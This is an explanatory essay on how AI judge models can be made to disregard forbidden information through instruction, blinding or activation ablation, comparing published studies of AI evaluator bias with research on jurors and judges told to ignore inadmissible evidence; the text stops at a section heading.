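# Making AI evaluators disregard information: instruction, blinding and ablation

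## What does it mean for an evaluator to disregard information?

An AI evaluator, or judge model, is a language model that scores, ranks or decides on something, such as an answer, a paper or a job application. Like a human examiner or juror, it often has forbidden information, meaning information that should not affect its verdict, such as an essay author's name, a candidate's race or an earlier reader's mark. There are three ways to keep this information out of a verdict: telling the evaluator to ignore it (instruction), hiding it from the evaluator (blinding) or, if the evaluator is a model, removing the model's internal representation of it while the model runs (ablation).

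*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual formats for AI evaluation, in which a model either scores a single answer against some criteria or picks the better of two answers. Developers use these verdicts to grade other models and as rewards in training. The judge's preferences matter more in training than they might seem to, because the model being trained learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a framework for screening résumés, also builds on the idea of using a model as a judge.

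AI evaluators have more recently been used in peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI conference, a large annual meeting of AI researchers, attached one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. Those reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers. That caution may not last, since King and Worthington, in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct.

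Some universities use such systems in admissions. For its 2025–26 round, Virginia Tech replaced one of the two human readers of each application essay with an AI reader. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), essays are scored on a 12-point scale, a second person reads the essay if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points, and only people decide whom to admit. The university had received 57,622 applications the year before. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) reports that each applicant submits four short essays and that the tool can scan about 250,000 essays in under an hour. Some schools use AI earlier in the process. At the Zucker School of Medicine in New York, an AI system is the first reader of some 5,000 applications a year, according to *AI will now read your medical school application*, from the medical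 colleges' association AAMC.

An application essay can reveal a name, a home town or a parent's job, which may have nothing to do with how well the applicant writes. Several of the 12 biases that Ye and colleagues catalogue involve similarly irrelevant information. A judge model may rate an answer more highly because it includes a citation, even a fabricated one, because the prompt says that 90% of people prefer it, or because it is attributed to a well-known model. King and Worthington cite earlier work on a similar concern that AI reviewers favour authors by institution, seniority or fame.

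### Where each method acts

A prompt is all the text a language model receives. It consists of the wording of the task and the input, which is the case the model has to judge. The model splits this text into short pieces and represents each piece as a list of numbers, which it recomputes through a series of layers. The list at one layer and one position in the text is called an activation. From the final activations, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next word. If the task is to answer "yes" or "no", the difference between those two logits measures how strongly the model favors one answer over the other.

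Instruction adds words to the prompt but leaves the case unchanged. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tried different versions, telling models to ignore a person's race and gender, not to discriminate, or to estimate what they would have decided without that information. In each version, the race and gender are still in the text and still enter the computation. Instruction therefore works only if the model can avoid using them or can cancel their effect.

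Blinding changes the input before the model receives it. To blind their models to race and gender, Christian and Mazor removed every mention of either and replaced "he" and "she" with "they". If the removal is complete, the verdict cannot depend on the removed information, however biased the model is. Complete removal is difficult because an evaluator may recover hidden information from what remains, such as a writing style or the name of a college, which is called leakage.

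Ablation changes the model's activations and leaves the text alone. Researchers usually look for a concept direction, a direction in activation space along which a concept such as gender varies. While the model runs, they set each activation's component along that direction to zero or a neutral value. The word "she" is still in the prompt, but the later layers should no longer be able to distinguish it from "he", at least along that direction. Ablation requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model normally lack, and it has no counterpart for human evaluators.

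An evaluator *f* that receives the legitimate content of a case, *x*, and the forbidden information, *z*, gives the verdict *f*(*x*, *z*). Adding an instruction *i* to disregard *z* changes the input but not the model, so the verdict becomes *f*(*x*, *z*, *i*). Blinding removes *z* from the input, giving *f*(*x*). Ablation gives *g*(*x*, *z*), where *g* is the same model with its activations altered.

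### Irrelevant information and barred information

Some forbidden information has no bearing on the right answer. Ye and colleagues, for example, take two solutions to a small vector arithmetic problem and add a reference to a nonexistent textbook to the wordier, weaker one. The reference has nothing to do with whether the arithmetic is right, so an evaluator that disregards it will, if anything, judge more accurately, and anyone who knows the right answer can check its judgment.

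Other information is relevant to the right answer, but a rule forbids its use. A confession that the police obtained unlawfully may be true. An employer might find that applicants above a certain age tend to leave sooner, but still have no right to reject them for their age. This sort of question has already reached court over screening software. A lawsuit claims that the AI tools of Workday, a large supplier of human resources software, discriminate against older, minority and disabled applicants, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026).

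Ignoring irrelevant information helps an evaluator's accuracy, so better models might be expected to improve at both. But ignoring barred information, such as the applicant's age, conflicts with accuracy, because training a model to predict outcomes well encourages it to use that information. A high accuracy score is then no evidence that the model obeyed the rule, and could even be a sign that it didn't.

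It is sometimes hard to say whether a piece of information is irrelevant. An author's name is irrelevant to the quality of a mathematical paper if the reviewer can check every line of the proof. A reviewer who can check only some of the lines has reason to think an established specialist's proof is more likely to be correct than a stranger's, so for that reviewer the name is weak evidence. Double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn one another's identities, hides the name from both reviewers.

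### Two tests of success

How would one know that an evaluator had disregarded something? The test that comes most readily to mind is to change the forbidden information and see whether the verdict moves. This is invariance:

*f*(*x*, *z*₁) = *f*(*x*, *z*₂)

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ might be two names on the same essay. The other test compares the verdict with the one that the same evaluator gives when it never had the information, the blind baseline:

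*f*(*x*, *z*) = *f*(*x*), with *z* absent

A test of a method compares the verdict reached with that method applied, such as *f*(*x*, *z*, *i*) for an instruction, with the untreated baseline *f*(*x*).

Published measures do not always distinguish invariance from agreement with a blind baseline. The robustness rate of Ye and colleagues is the share of cases in which a judge's verdict stays the same after a change that should not matter. When the change swaps the order of two answers, the rate tests invariance. When the change adds a fake citation to an answer that had none, the original run was blind to the citation, so the same formula measures agreement with the blind baseline. Ye and colleagues also rerun the unchanged prompt and report how often the verdict stays the same, since a judge may change its pick by chance.

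An invented example shows why the distinction matters. A judge model gives an essay 6.0 when it has no information about the author. It gives the same essay 7.2 under a professor's name and 6.4 under a student's name. When the examiner adds an instruction to ignore the author, the essay scores 7.0 under either name.

| Author line (invented example) | Score without instruction | Distance from blind score of 6.0 | Score with instruction | Distance from blind score of 6.0 |
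|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 7.2 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Student | 6.4 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap between the two | 0.8 | | 0.0 | |

The instruction fully passes the invariance test because it removes the professor's 0.8 advantage. But both scores are now 1.0 above the blind score, and the student's is further from it than before the instruction. Although the model treats the two authors alike, it does not judge the essay as it would have without knowing who wrote it. Christian and Mazor found that the two tests also give different results in real models.

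Exact agreement with the blind baseline guarantees invariance, because if *f*(*x*, *z*₁) and *f*(*x*, *z*₂) both equal *f*(*x*), they equal each other. Approximate agreement gives approximate invariance, so if both scores lie within 0.2 of the blind score, they lie within 0.4 of each other. But invariance doesn't guarantee agreement with the blind baseline. It doesn't make the scores useful either, since a model that gave every essay 7.0 would be perfectly invariant.

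Whether the extra 1.0 does any harm depends on how the score is used. If the examiner only wants a ranking and the instruction raises every essay's score by the same amount, the order doesn't change. But if the pass mark is 6.5, the essay fails when graded blind and passes with the instruction. There is also little reason to expect the same increase for every essay, and if it varies, the ranking can change too.

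Agreement with the blind baseline is the more demanding test, but it does not show that a verdict is right, because it tests only for the influence of *z* and not for the evaluator's other faults. A study covered in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) found that AI tools typically award higher marks than human markers do. Such a tool could match its own blind score exactly and still be too generous.

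### Why a model has a measurable blind baseline and a person does not

An examiner can get a model's blind verdict on a single essay by submitting it without the author's name, then submit it separately with the name and compare the two verdicts. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same from one run to the next, and a new conversation normally starts with no trace of the last, so any difference beyond chance comes from the name.

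Christian and Mazor adapted 65 scenarios from an existing dataset by Tamkin and colleagues. In each, someone must decide for or against a person, for example on a loan or a promotion. They wrote eight versions of each scenario, one for every combination of two genders and four races, which made 520 prompts, and added 65 blind prompts that left out race and gender. They measured a model's response as the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no". When the models weren't told to ignore anything, mentioning race and gender shifted this difference up or down by an average of 1.34 logits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 3.85 in GPT-4.1, a commercial one. A shift of 1.34 multiplies or divides the odds of a "yes" by nearly 4, and a shift of 3.85 does so by about 47.

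Measuring bias case by case also reveals biases that cancel out in an average. If a model unduly favours one applicant and is equally unfair to another, its average bias is zero, but it has treated both wrongly. Christian and Mazor make this argument about models that side with the user in a dispute, saying that a bias towards one user does not offset a bias against another.

The measurement needs some care because model reviewers can give different scores to identical input. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of AI peer review, had each of its models review ten papers ten times to measure this variation. Suppose the scores in the essay example vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the student version then scores 0.4 above the blind version, the difference means little after one run of each. With ten runs of each, the difference has a standard error of 0.22, which is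 still too large to rule out chance confidently, and with forty the standard error falls to 0.11. Reading the logits directly, where a provider allows it, avoids most of this noise.

The blind run must also use the same version of the model as the informed one. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) traces how AI review scores change between model versions and argues against treating the scores as stable measurements of a paper's quality. Someone also has to decide what counts as "absent". One can delete the author line or leave it blank, and a model may score the two texts differently.

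None of this is possible with a person. If Virginia Tech wanted to know whether a human reader's 9 would have been an 8 without the applicant's home town, it could not have the same reader score the essay again, because the reader would remember both the town and the 9. A new reader who never learned the town would have different standards. Under the university's old system, two human readers had to differ by more than four points out of 12 before a third stepped in, so a one-point gap between readers could easily have other causes. The university could not rely on the first reader's guess either. Research on hindsight bias, which Christian and Mazor review, finds that people cannot reliably reconstruct what they would have thought without a piece of knowledge, even with explicit instructions or a reward for doing so.

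Researchers can randomly divide many people into groups, give the forbidden information to only some of the groups, and compare the averages. This can show that the information sways people in general, and roughly by how much, but not whether it swayed a particular reader on a particular essay.

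## Do jurors and judges disregard evidence when told to?

Courts have long relied on instructions to keep inadmissible evidence from influencing verdicts. When a witness mentions something inadmissible, the judge usually tells the jurors to disregard it and continues the trial. Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, distinguishes this from a limiting instruction, which allows jurors to use evidence for one purpose but not another. For example, a judge may let jurors use a defendant's old conviction to doubt his testimony, but not to infer that he committed the new crime.

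American appeal courts presume that jurors obey instructions to disregard evidence. One federal court, quoted in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005), said courts should abandon the presumption only when jurors would almost certainly fail to obey and the harm to the defendant would probably be devastating. The Supreme Court has made an exception for a co-defendant's confession. Justice Robert Jackson said all practicing lawyers know the presumption to be "unmitigated fiction", and Judge Learned Hand said that limiting instructions require a "mental gymnastic" beyond anybody's powers. The main alternative to an instruction is a mistrial, but courts have been extremely hesitant to order one because of the cost, according to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024).

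### The Chicago insurance experiment

One of the earliest experiments on the question came from the University of Chicago's jury project in the 1950s. Thirty mock juries of adults eligible for jury service listened to a recording of a trial in which a passenger injured in a car crash sued the driver of the other car. The driver's liability was reasonably clear, and 28 of the juries found for the passenger. The recordings differed only in what the jurors heard about the driver's insurance, which has no bearing on how badly the passenger was hurt. Wistrich and colleagues give the average awards:

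| What the jurors heard | Average award |
|---|---|
| The driver has no insurance | $33,000 |
| The driver has insurance, and nobody objects | $37,000 |
| The driver has insurance, a lawyer objects, and the judge tells the jurors to disregard it | $46,000 |

In an experiment reported by Dale Broeder, juries' average award was $4,000 higher when the driver had insurance, and a further $9,000 higher when the judge told jurors to ignore the insurance. Broeder concluded that the "fuss" had emphasised it. But every jury heard something about insurance, so there was no blind baseline to show which of the three averages was closest to what juries would have awarded without that information. With only thirty juries, a few generous ones could also have moved an average by thousands of dollars.

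### Reducing an effect and removing it

In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) pooled 175 statistical tests from 48 of the many experiments that followed, with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and telling jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. Sandberg and colleagues note that the effects ranged from small to large. Jurors seemed more likely to comply if the judge gave a reason for the ruling. When a lawyer contested evidence and the judge admitted it, the dispute made the evidence more prominent, and it had a significant effect on verdicts.

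Sklansky argues that lawyers and psychologists often misread this research as showing that instructions don't work, when an instruction can reduce an effect without removing it. To test whether an instruction removes the effect, researchers must compare jurors who had both the evidence and the instruction with jurors who had neither, or *f*(*x*, *z*, *i*) with *f*(*x*) in the notation used earlier. To test whether it reduces the effect, they must compare the first group with jurors who heard the evidence but got no instruction, *f*(*x*, *z*). Some experiments make only the comparison with *f*(*x*), which Sklansky likens to testing a drug by comparing patients who took it with people who never had the disease.

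Sklansky lists 33 published studies of mock jurors. The instruction worked in some and failed or backfired in others, and even studies with the same design generally got different results. Later writers have sometimes misreported the favourable results. An early study at the London School of Economics found that an instruction completely removed the effect of a defendant's prior conviction in both a rape case and a theft case, but others have cited it as finding a slight reduction, success in only one of the two cases, or no effect.

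A more recent experiment has all the groups that Sklansky asks for. Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, recruited 1,432 Americans online to judge a deliberately ambiguous case, in which a man stood accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. Some participants also heard about an illegal wiretap in which he admitted the theft. Engel and colleagues report the results as odds, which convert to these approximate conviction rates:

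| What the participants heard | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| No wiretap | 56% |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 94% |
| Wiretap, told to disregard it | 82% |
| Wiretap, told that it violated the defendant's constitutional rights | 83% |
| Wiretap, told that disregarding is difficult and asked to make an effort | 75% |
| Wiretap, offered 50 cents for matching the majority of people who never heard it | 75% |

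The plain instruction moved the conviction rate about a third of the way back to the blind baseline, and the best versions moved it about halfway. All four reductions were statistically significant, and so were all four remaining gaps from the baseline. The bonus result is hard to interpret because 56% of the people who never heard the wiretap voted guilty, so a participant who could perfectly reconstruct their view would have earned the money by voting guilty.

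Engel and colleagues originally planned to study prior convictions. They tried five versions of this evidence, from a co-worker's vague suspicions to a police officer's report of a theft on the same premises, but none significantly raised the conviction rate. A study needs to show that forbidden information sways people before it can test whether they can disregard it, because otherwise there is no effect for the instruction to remove.

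### Are judges any better?

A judge usually has to look at evidence before excluding it. If the same judge then decides the case without a jury, he or she must disregard that evidence, and the law presumes that judges can. The one earlier experiment on the question found that evidence excluded by a colleague's ruling swayed judges about as much as it swayed laypeople, although judges might be expected to do better because they understand the purpose of the rules and have practice in applying them.

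Wistrich and colleagues tested 265 sitting judges at five judicial education conferences. They wrote seven scenarios, each with a control version and at least one suppression version that added inadmissible information. Each judge received only some of the scenarios, and one version of each. In most suppression versions, the judge first had to rule on whether the information was admissible, and the figures below cover only judges who excluded it. In the settlement scenario, judges instead read a reminder of the admissibility rule.

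| Decision, and the forbidden information | Judges without it | Judges who had to disregard it |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for a lost arm; the plaintiff had demanded $175,000 in settlement talks | $1,396,000 on average | $612,000 |
| The same case; the plaintiff had demanded $10 million | $808,000 on average | $2,210,000 |
| Contract dispute; the plaintiff had told his lawyer that he never asked for the film credit he now claims | 55.6% find for plaintiff (25 of 45) | 29.2% (7 of 24) |
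| Sexual assault; the complainant's sexual history | 49.1% convict (27 of 55) | 20.0% (7 of 35) |
| Damages for an injured arm; the plaintiff's old fraud convictions | $778,000 on average | $685,000 |
| Drug sentencing; facts that the prosecution had promised not to use | 78 months | 85.9 months on average |
| Legality of a car search; the drugs and gun that it turned up | 23.9% find probable cause (11 of 46) | 27.7% (13 of 47) |
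| Robbery; a confession taken after the suspect asked for a lawyer | 17.7% convict (9 of 51) | 20.7% (11 of 53) |

The judges failed to disregard the evidence in the settlement, contract, sexual assault and sentencing cases, where the differences were statistically significant. The difference for the old fraud convictions was only marginal. Some judges seem to have expected trouble disregarding what they had learned. In the contract case, where they had listened to a privileged conversation between the plaintiff and his lawyer, one judge added a box labelled "recuse self" to the questionnaire and ticked it.

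The difference can't be due entirely to which judges excluded the evidence, though they weren't a random sample and may have been reluctant to convict anyone. About half the judges who didn't see the complainant's sexual history convicted, so if seeing it had no effect, about 24 of the 48 who did see it should have convicted. Only 7 of the 35 who excluded it did, which would leave 17 convictions to come from the other 13 judges.

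A more serious limitation, which Sklansky also raises about jurors, is that Wistrich and colleagues did not randomly assign any judges to see the information and be free to use it. Their results show that judges who exclude evidence still decide differently from judges who never saw it, but not whether excluding it helps at all. In the contract, sexual assault and fraud-conviction cases, some judges chose to admit the evidence, and their decisions did not differ significantly from those of the judges who excluded it. But only 12 or 13 judges admitted it in each case, and they may have thought it more important than their colleagues did.

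The two successes are surprising. The confession included a detail only the robber could have known, yet it barely changed the conviction rate. The outcome of the search also made little difference, although psychologists almost always find that people who know how something turned out think it was more predictable. The samples were large enough to rule out a big effect with some confidence, but not a small one. In the search scenario, the experiment had an 87% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 percentage points, but only a 21% chance of detecting one of 10.

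Both successes involved constitutional rights, but Wistrich and colleagues doubt that this explains them, because judges also take the confidentiality of lawyers' conversations very seriously. They tentatively suggest that judges are more careful when a higher court is likely to check the decision. Defendants often appeal convictions and rulings on searches, but the size of an award for pain rarely leads to a reversal, and the prosecution can't appeal an acquittal. They also suggest a separate explanation for each success. Judges may decide about searches by rules of thumb, such as never accepting an officer's vague claim to have smelled drugs, so the outcome of the search has little effect on their ruling. In the robbery case, judges who knew that the confession was influencing them may have demanded stronger proof from the remaining evidence. If so, they corrected for the confession rather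 than ignoring it, and the correction happened to be about the right size.

### Why instructions fail

Trying not to think about something can bring it to mind. According to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic processes, this happens because a person has to keep a thought available to check that it is absent. In an experiment by Wegner and colleagues, students asked not to think of a white bear reported thinking of one more than once a minute. When they were later free to think of it, they did so more often than they otherwise would have. The theory predicts that suppression becomes harder when people have a lot else to keep track of, as jurors do.

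Sklansky replies that a judge usually asks jurors not to rely on a piece of evidence, rather than to forget it. A juror can remember a confession and still decide that the remaining evidence is too weak to convict. Ironic processes may therefore explain why jurors keep thinking about an excluded remark, but they are not enough to explain why it changes their verdict.

Another proposed cause is reactance, people's tendency to reassert a threatened freedom. In one experiment that Wistrich and colleagues describe, people who had supported a position largely reversed themselves after being told that they had "no choice" but to agree with it. Jurors may similarly resent a judge who tells them what they may think about. Wolf and Montgomery (1977) found that mock jurors ignored police testimony that the judge had ruled inadmissible, unless the judge also admonished them about it. But Sklansky points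 out that the testimony was excluded on a bizarre ground, that the officer's stakeout supposedly "did not legally extend" to what he saw the defendant do. The jurors may have rejected the ruling because it made no sense. Reactance also does little to explain the behaviour of judges, because in most of the scenarios the order to disregard the evidence was their own.

Jurors may also use the evidence deliberately because they want to reach the true answer. The clearest support comes from an experiment by Kassin and Sommers (1997), which Wistrich and colleagues report in detail. College students read about a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a male neighbour. Only 24% of those who read just the other, weak evidence found him guilty. When the prosecution also had an incriminating recording of a phone call and the judge admitted it, 79% did. The remaining students read about the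 recording and the judge's instruction to disregard it. Of these, 55% convicted when the judge's reason was that the police had no warrant, but 24% did when the reason was that the recording was inaudible, the same as in the group that never learned of it.

The jurors set the recording aside when they had reason to think it worthless, but still used it to some extent when it was relevant and barred. A simple inability to put it out of their minds doesn't explain this difference, because both groups should then have failed to disregard it.

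Motive can't be the full explanation, however. The judges in the settlement scenario awarded less when the plaintiff had demanded a small sum and more when he had demanded a huge one. As Wistrich and colleagues say, it is hard to imagine a sense of justice that would make a judge do this on purpose. The demand seems to have worked as an anchor, shifting the judges' awards towards it without their intending it.

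People also have trouble undoing conclusions they have already drawn from information. Golding and Hauselt (1994) had students rate how nice a teaching assistant was on a ten-point scale. Students who had heard nothing against her gave her an average of 9.33, and those who had heard an unflattering story gave her 6.58. When the person who told the story then asked students to forget it because she shouldn't have told them, the average was almost the same, at 6.71. When she said instead that she had been thinking of someone else, students no longer had a good reason to hold the story against the assistant, but their average rating was 8.09, still more than a point below that of students who had never heard it.

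One explanation is that information changes how people interpret the other things they know. A student who hears that the assistant is unkind may take an ordinary remark from her as a slight, and still see it that way after learning that the story was false. Hindsight bias may arise in a similar way, with people who know an outcome giving more weight to the events that pointed to it than to those that pointed to other outcomes.

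This fits the story model, a popular theory that jurors assemble the evidence into a narrative and interpret each new item in light of it. Removing one item would then mean rebuilding the narrative. Sklansky doesn't think this is impossible, because jurors revise their stories as new evidence arrives and could presumably drop an item as they do so. Whether they can may depend on the item. *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence* (Pickel, Karam and Warner, 2009) reports two experiments in which mock jurors ignored inadmissible evidence when it was neutral but not when it was unusual.

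### What helps people comply

Discrediting the evidence has the best support of the remedies psychologists have tried. The inaudible recording is one example. In another, Fein and colleagues (1997) gave mock jurors a reason to suspect the motives of whoever had brought up the information. A defence lawyer questioned why the press had printed incriminating material about the defendant in one study, and why the prosecutor had introduced inadmissible testimony in the other. According to Sandberg and colleagues, jurors in both studies then convicted at similar rates to jurors who had never come across the information.

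Explaining the legal rule is less reliable. Steblay and colleagues found that a rationale may increase compliance, but Pickel (1995) found that mock jurors followed an instruction to disregard a prior conviction only when the judge did not explain it. In the wiretap experiment of Engel and colleagues, explaining the constitutional violation worked no better than the plain instruction. The effect of an explanation seems to depend on whether it makes jurors find the evidence less convincing. This limits its use, because much evidence is barred for reasons unrelated to its reliability, and a judge can't honestly call a clear recording inaudible. A judge also can't cast suspicion on one side's motives without appearing partial, so a lawyer has to do it.

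Sandberg and colleagues combined four measures in a mock trial for second-degree murder after a shooting in a bar. At the start, they asked the jurors to commit to disregarding inadmissible evidence and to offer advice that would help future jurors do so. After an old conviction of the defendant came up, the judge explained that old convictions are legally less relevant than new ones, and the defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had mentioned the conviction because its case was weak.

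Their first study gave 322 people every possible combination of the four measures, from none to all. Of the 15 effects that they tested, counting each measure alone and every interaction, only the interaction of all four was statistically significant, with a *p*-value of 0.03. They did not correct for the number of tests. With 15 independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, there is a 54% chance of at least one false positive even if nothing works. The second study therefore matters more. It randomly assigned 624 new participants to four groups:

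| Group | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| Never heard of the prior conviction | 43.5% (70 of 161) |
| Heard of it, no objection | 44.7% (68 of 152) |
| Heard of it, judge told them to disregard it | 46.5% (72 of 155) |
| Heard of it, instruction plus all four measures | 37.2% (58 of 156) |

Sandberg and colleagues see early promise in the package because it produced fewer convictions than the instruction alone. The evidence is thin because the four groups did not differ significantly overall, and the package differed significantly from the instruction alone only on a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference in just the predicted direction (*p* = 0.049, against 0.098 on the ordinary two-tailed test).

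Counting fewer convictions as success is also a problem, because the jurors had almost no bias to correct. The prior conviction raised the guilty rate by only 1.2 percentage points, which is well within chance. The guilty rate was 6.3 points below the blind baseline with the package and 3.0 points above it with the plain instruction. Neither difference is large enough to be sure of, but if anything the package made jurors too lenient. That would not be surprising, because a lawyer who tells jurors that the prosecution's case is weak gives them a reason to acquit whether or not they have heard about the old conviction. Sommers and Kassin (2001) also found overcorrection, especially in jurors who enjoy thinking hard about problems.

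The research that Wistrich and colleagues review suggests that people can disregard information more easily when it has been discredited, when they can reach a sound decision without it, when it is not vivid or emotionally charged, and when they aren't struggling with other mental work at the same time. The failure of an instruction is therefore both most likely and most harmful in a close case where the excluded evidence is shocking or would settle the matter.

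### Mock trials and real juries

It is unclear how much of this carries over to actual trials. Participants in Sandberg and colleagues' second study spent an average of 8.4 minutes on it, whereas real jurors may sit for days or weeks, and no defendant's freedom depended on the answer. A real trial could increase compliance, because jurors have more reason to take the judge's instruction seriously, or reduce it, because they have more reason to worry about releasing a murderer. Sklansky is not very concerned about the use of mock jurors in itself, because studies comparing them with real jurors have found no major, consistent differences in how they reason.

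Sklansky criticizes how researchers have designed and reported the experiments. Some of the instructions were so badly worded that a juror could follow them exactly and still use the evidence in the forbidden way. In one bank robbery case, the judge told jurors to consider the defendant's record only as far as it helped to identify the robber, wording that practically encourages them to conclude that a man who has robbed before has robbed again. Some researchers also took the lack of a statistically significant difference as proof that an instruction had no effect, when their samples may have been too small to detect a moderate one. And some asked participants whether the defendant was guilty instead of how they would vote, although a juror can believe that someone is guilty and still vote to acquit for lack of admissible proof.

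Most of the experiments also left out deliberation. Real jurors have to defend their reasoning to one another, and when one brings up excluded evidence, another may object. Studies that recorded mock deliberations have found jurors objecting in this way, though they may have behaved unusually well because they knew researchers were watching. Kerwin and Shaffer (1994) found that an instruction to disregard police testimony appeared wholly effective for people who deliberated but only partly effective for those who decided alone. London and Nunez (2000) also found that deliberation helped.

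On balance, direct comparisons suggest that deliberation helps jurors follow instructions to disregard evidence, so experiments without deliberation probably make juries look somewhat worse than they are. Sklansky says that no study suggests the opposite, but Wistrich and colleagues cite a 1970s study by Hans and Doob in which deliberation increased the effect of a prior conviction on verdicts. Deliberation doesn't seem to work by changing what jurors privately think, however. In Kerwin and Shaffer's experiment, jurors who deliberated changed their verdicts in response to the instruction, but not their beliefs about whether the defendant had done it.

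## Do AI evaluators disregard information when told to?

Jurors usually hear inadmissible evidence because of a mistake in court, whereas AI evaluators more often receive forbidden information because of how developers have built the software around them. In a common arrangement, one model writes a text, a judge model scores it, and a text that scores too low is revised and scored again. The record passed along with the revised text may include the old score. The new score should depend only on the revised text, but the old score could anchor it, much as the settlement demands shifted judges' damages awards.

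### A previous score in the prompt

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) measured this effect in eight judge models. Another model wrote 20 texts meant to be competent but not exceptional, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

The prompt came in three versions. The first contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. The second also said that the text was a revision. The third added the attempt number and a previous score, which the experimenters had drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. Each judge scored each text 100 times per version at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). Of the 192,000 scoring attempts, 185,271 produced a usable score.

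The table compares the version with a previous score to the version with no metadata, which is the blind baseline.

| Judge model | Shift in average score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
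| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw a previous score, although for two of the seven the shift was tiny. Neither price nor size prevented the shift. The two commercial models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, shifted the most, and among the three Llama models the smallest shifted far more than the other two. The shift also depended on the type of text, averaging only −0.05 for code review but about −0.3 for the other three types. Judges' ability to check the work doesn't seem to explain this difference, because factual answers can also be checked and their scores shifted the most.

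Scores near 5 have more room to fall than to rise, which could produce a downward shift without any anchoring. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 60 combinations of judge and text with a blind score between 3 and 4.5. The score still fell in 50 of them, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23.

Letting the previous score influence them may not have been a mistake on the judges' part. The score was worthless, but only the experimenters knew that, so to the judges it was relevant information. A human examiner who heard that a colleague had failed an earlier draft would also have some reason to look harder at the new one. A developer who wants each verdict to be independent has to tell the judge to disregard earlier scores.

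### What a warning changes

Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, to score one of the summaries only by the criteria and to disregard previous scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata, which they described as included for tracking. They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the judge must go through the criteria one at a time before giving a score. The previous scores were 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's averages.

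| Prompt | Score with no metadata | Score with a previous score | Shift | Distance from the untreated blind score of 4.245 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | −0.429 |
| Chain of thought | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | −0.420 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.202 |

Kapetanovic and colleagues judge each prompt by how much the metadata shifts the score under that prompt. By that measure, the warning did not help and chain of thought made the shift larger. But both prompts also raised the score when there was no metadata to disregard. If the aim is to reproduce the verdict that the judge would have given with a plain prompt and no previous score, the warning closed more than half of the gap and chain of thought barely changed it.

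The warning can hardly be called a success. The previous score lowered the verdict as much as before, but the warning happened to make the judge more lenient, so the two errors partly cancelled. For this summary, that was enough to bring the average back above the pass mark, but there is no reason to expect the errors to offset each other as well on another text.

The warning did make the new score almost independent of the previous score's value. With the plain prompt, each extra point in the previous score added 0.267 to the new score, so a text with a previous score of 3.9 got about 0.8 more than the same text with a previous score of 1.0. With the warning, the slope was −0.007. But the judge still scored the text 0.457 lower with any previous score than with none. Someone who tested only for invariance, by swapping one previous score for another, would miss this difference and conclude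 that the judge ignored previous scores. Christian and Mazor also found this gap between invariance and agreement with a blind baseline in real models.

A judge might ignore the size of a previous score and still react to its presence because it draws a conclusion from the metadata as a whole. Every previous score in the experiment was a fail, and the prompt called the text a revision, so even a judge that disregarded the number could infer that somebody had rejected an earlier draft. Kapetanovic and colleagues can't test this, because their prompt with a previous score also differed from the others in its layout and in giving the attempt number. They say a test would need a version with the same layout and an irrelevant number.

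A judge's score can stay flat as the previous score changes, even when the prompt contains no warning. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it included a previous score. The probability that its score began with a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero, whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. Llama-3.3-70B was just as flat on its version of this test, but its score with metadata was within 0.02 of its blind score, so it had ignored the number. Because the slope is the same in both cases, only a comparison with the blind score shows whether the judge ignored the metadata.

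### The same warning on a classification task

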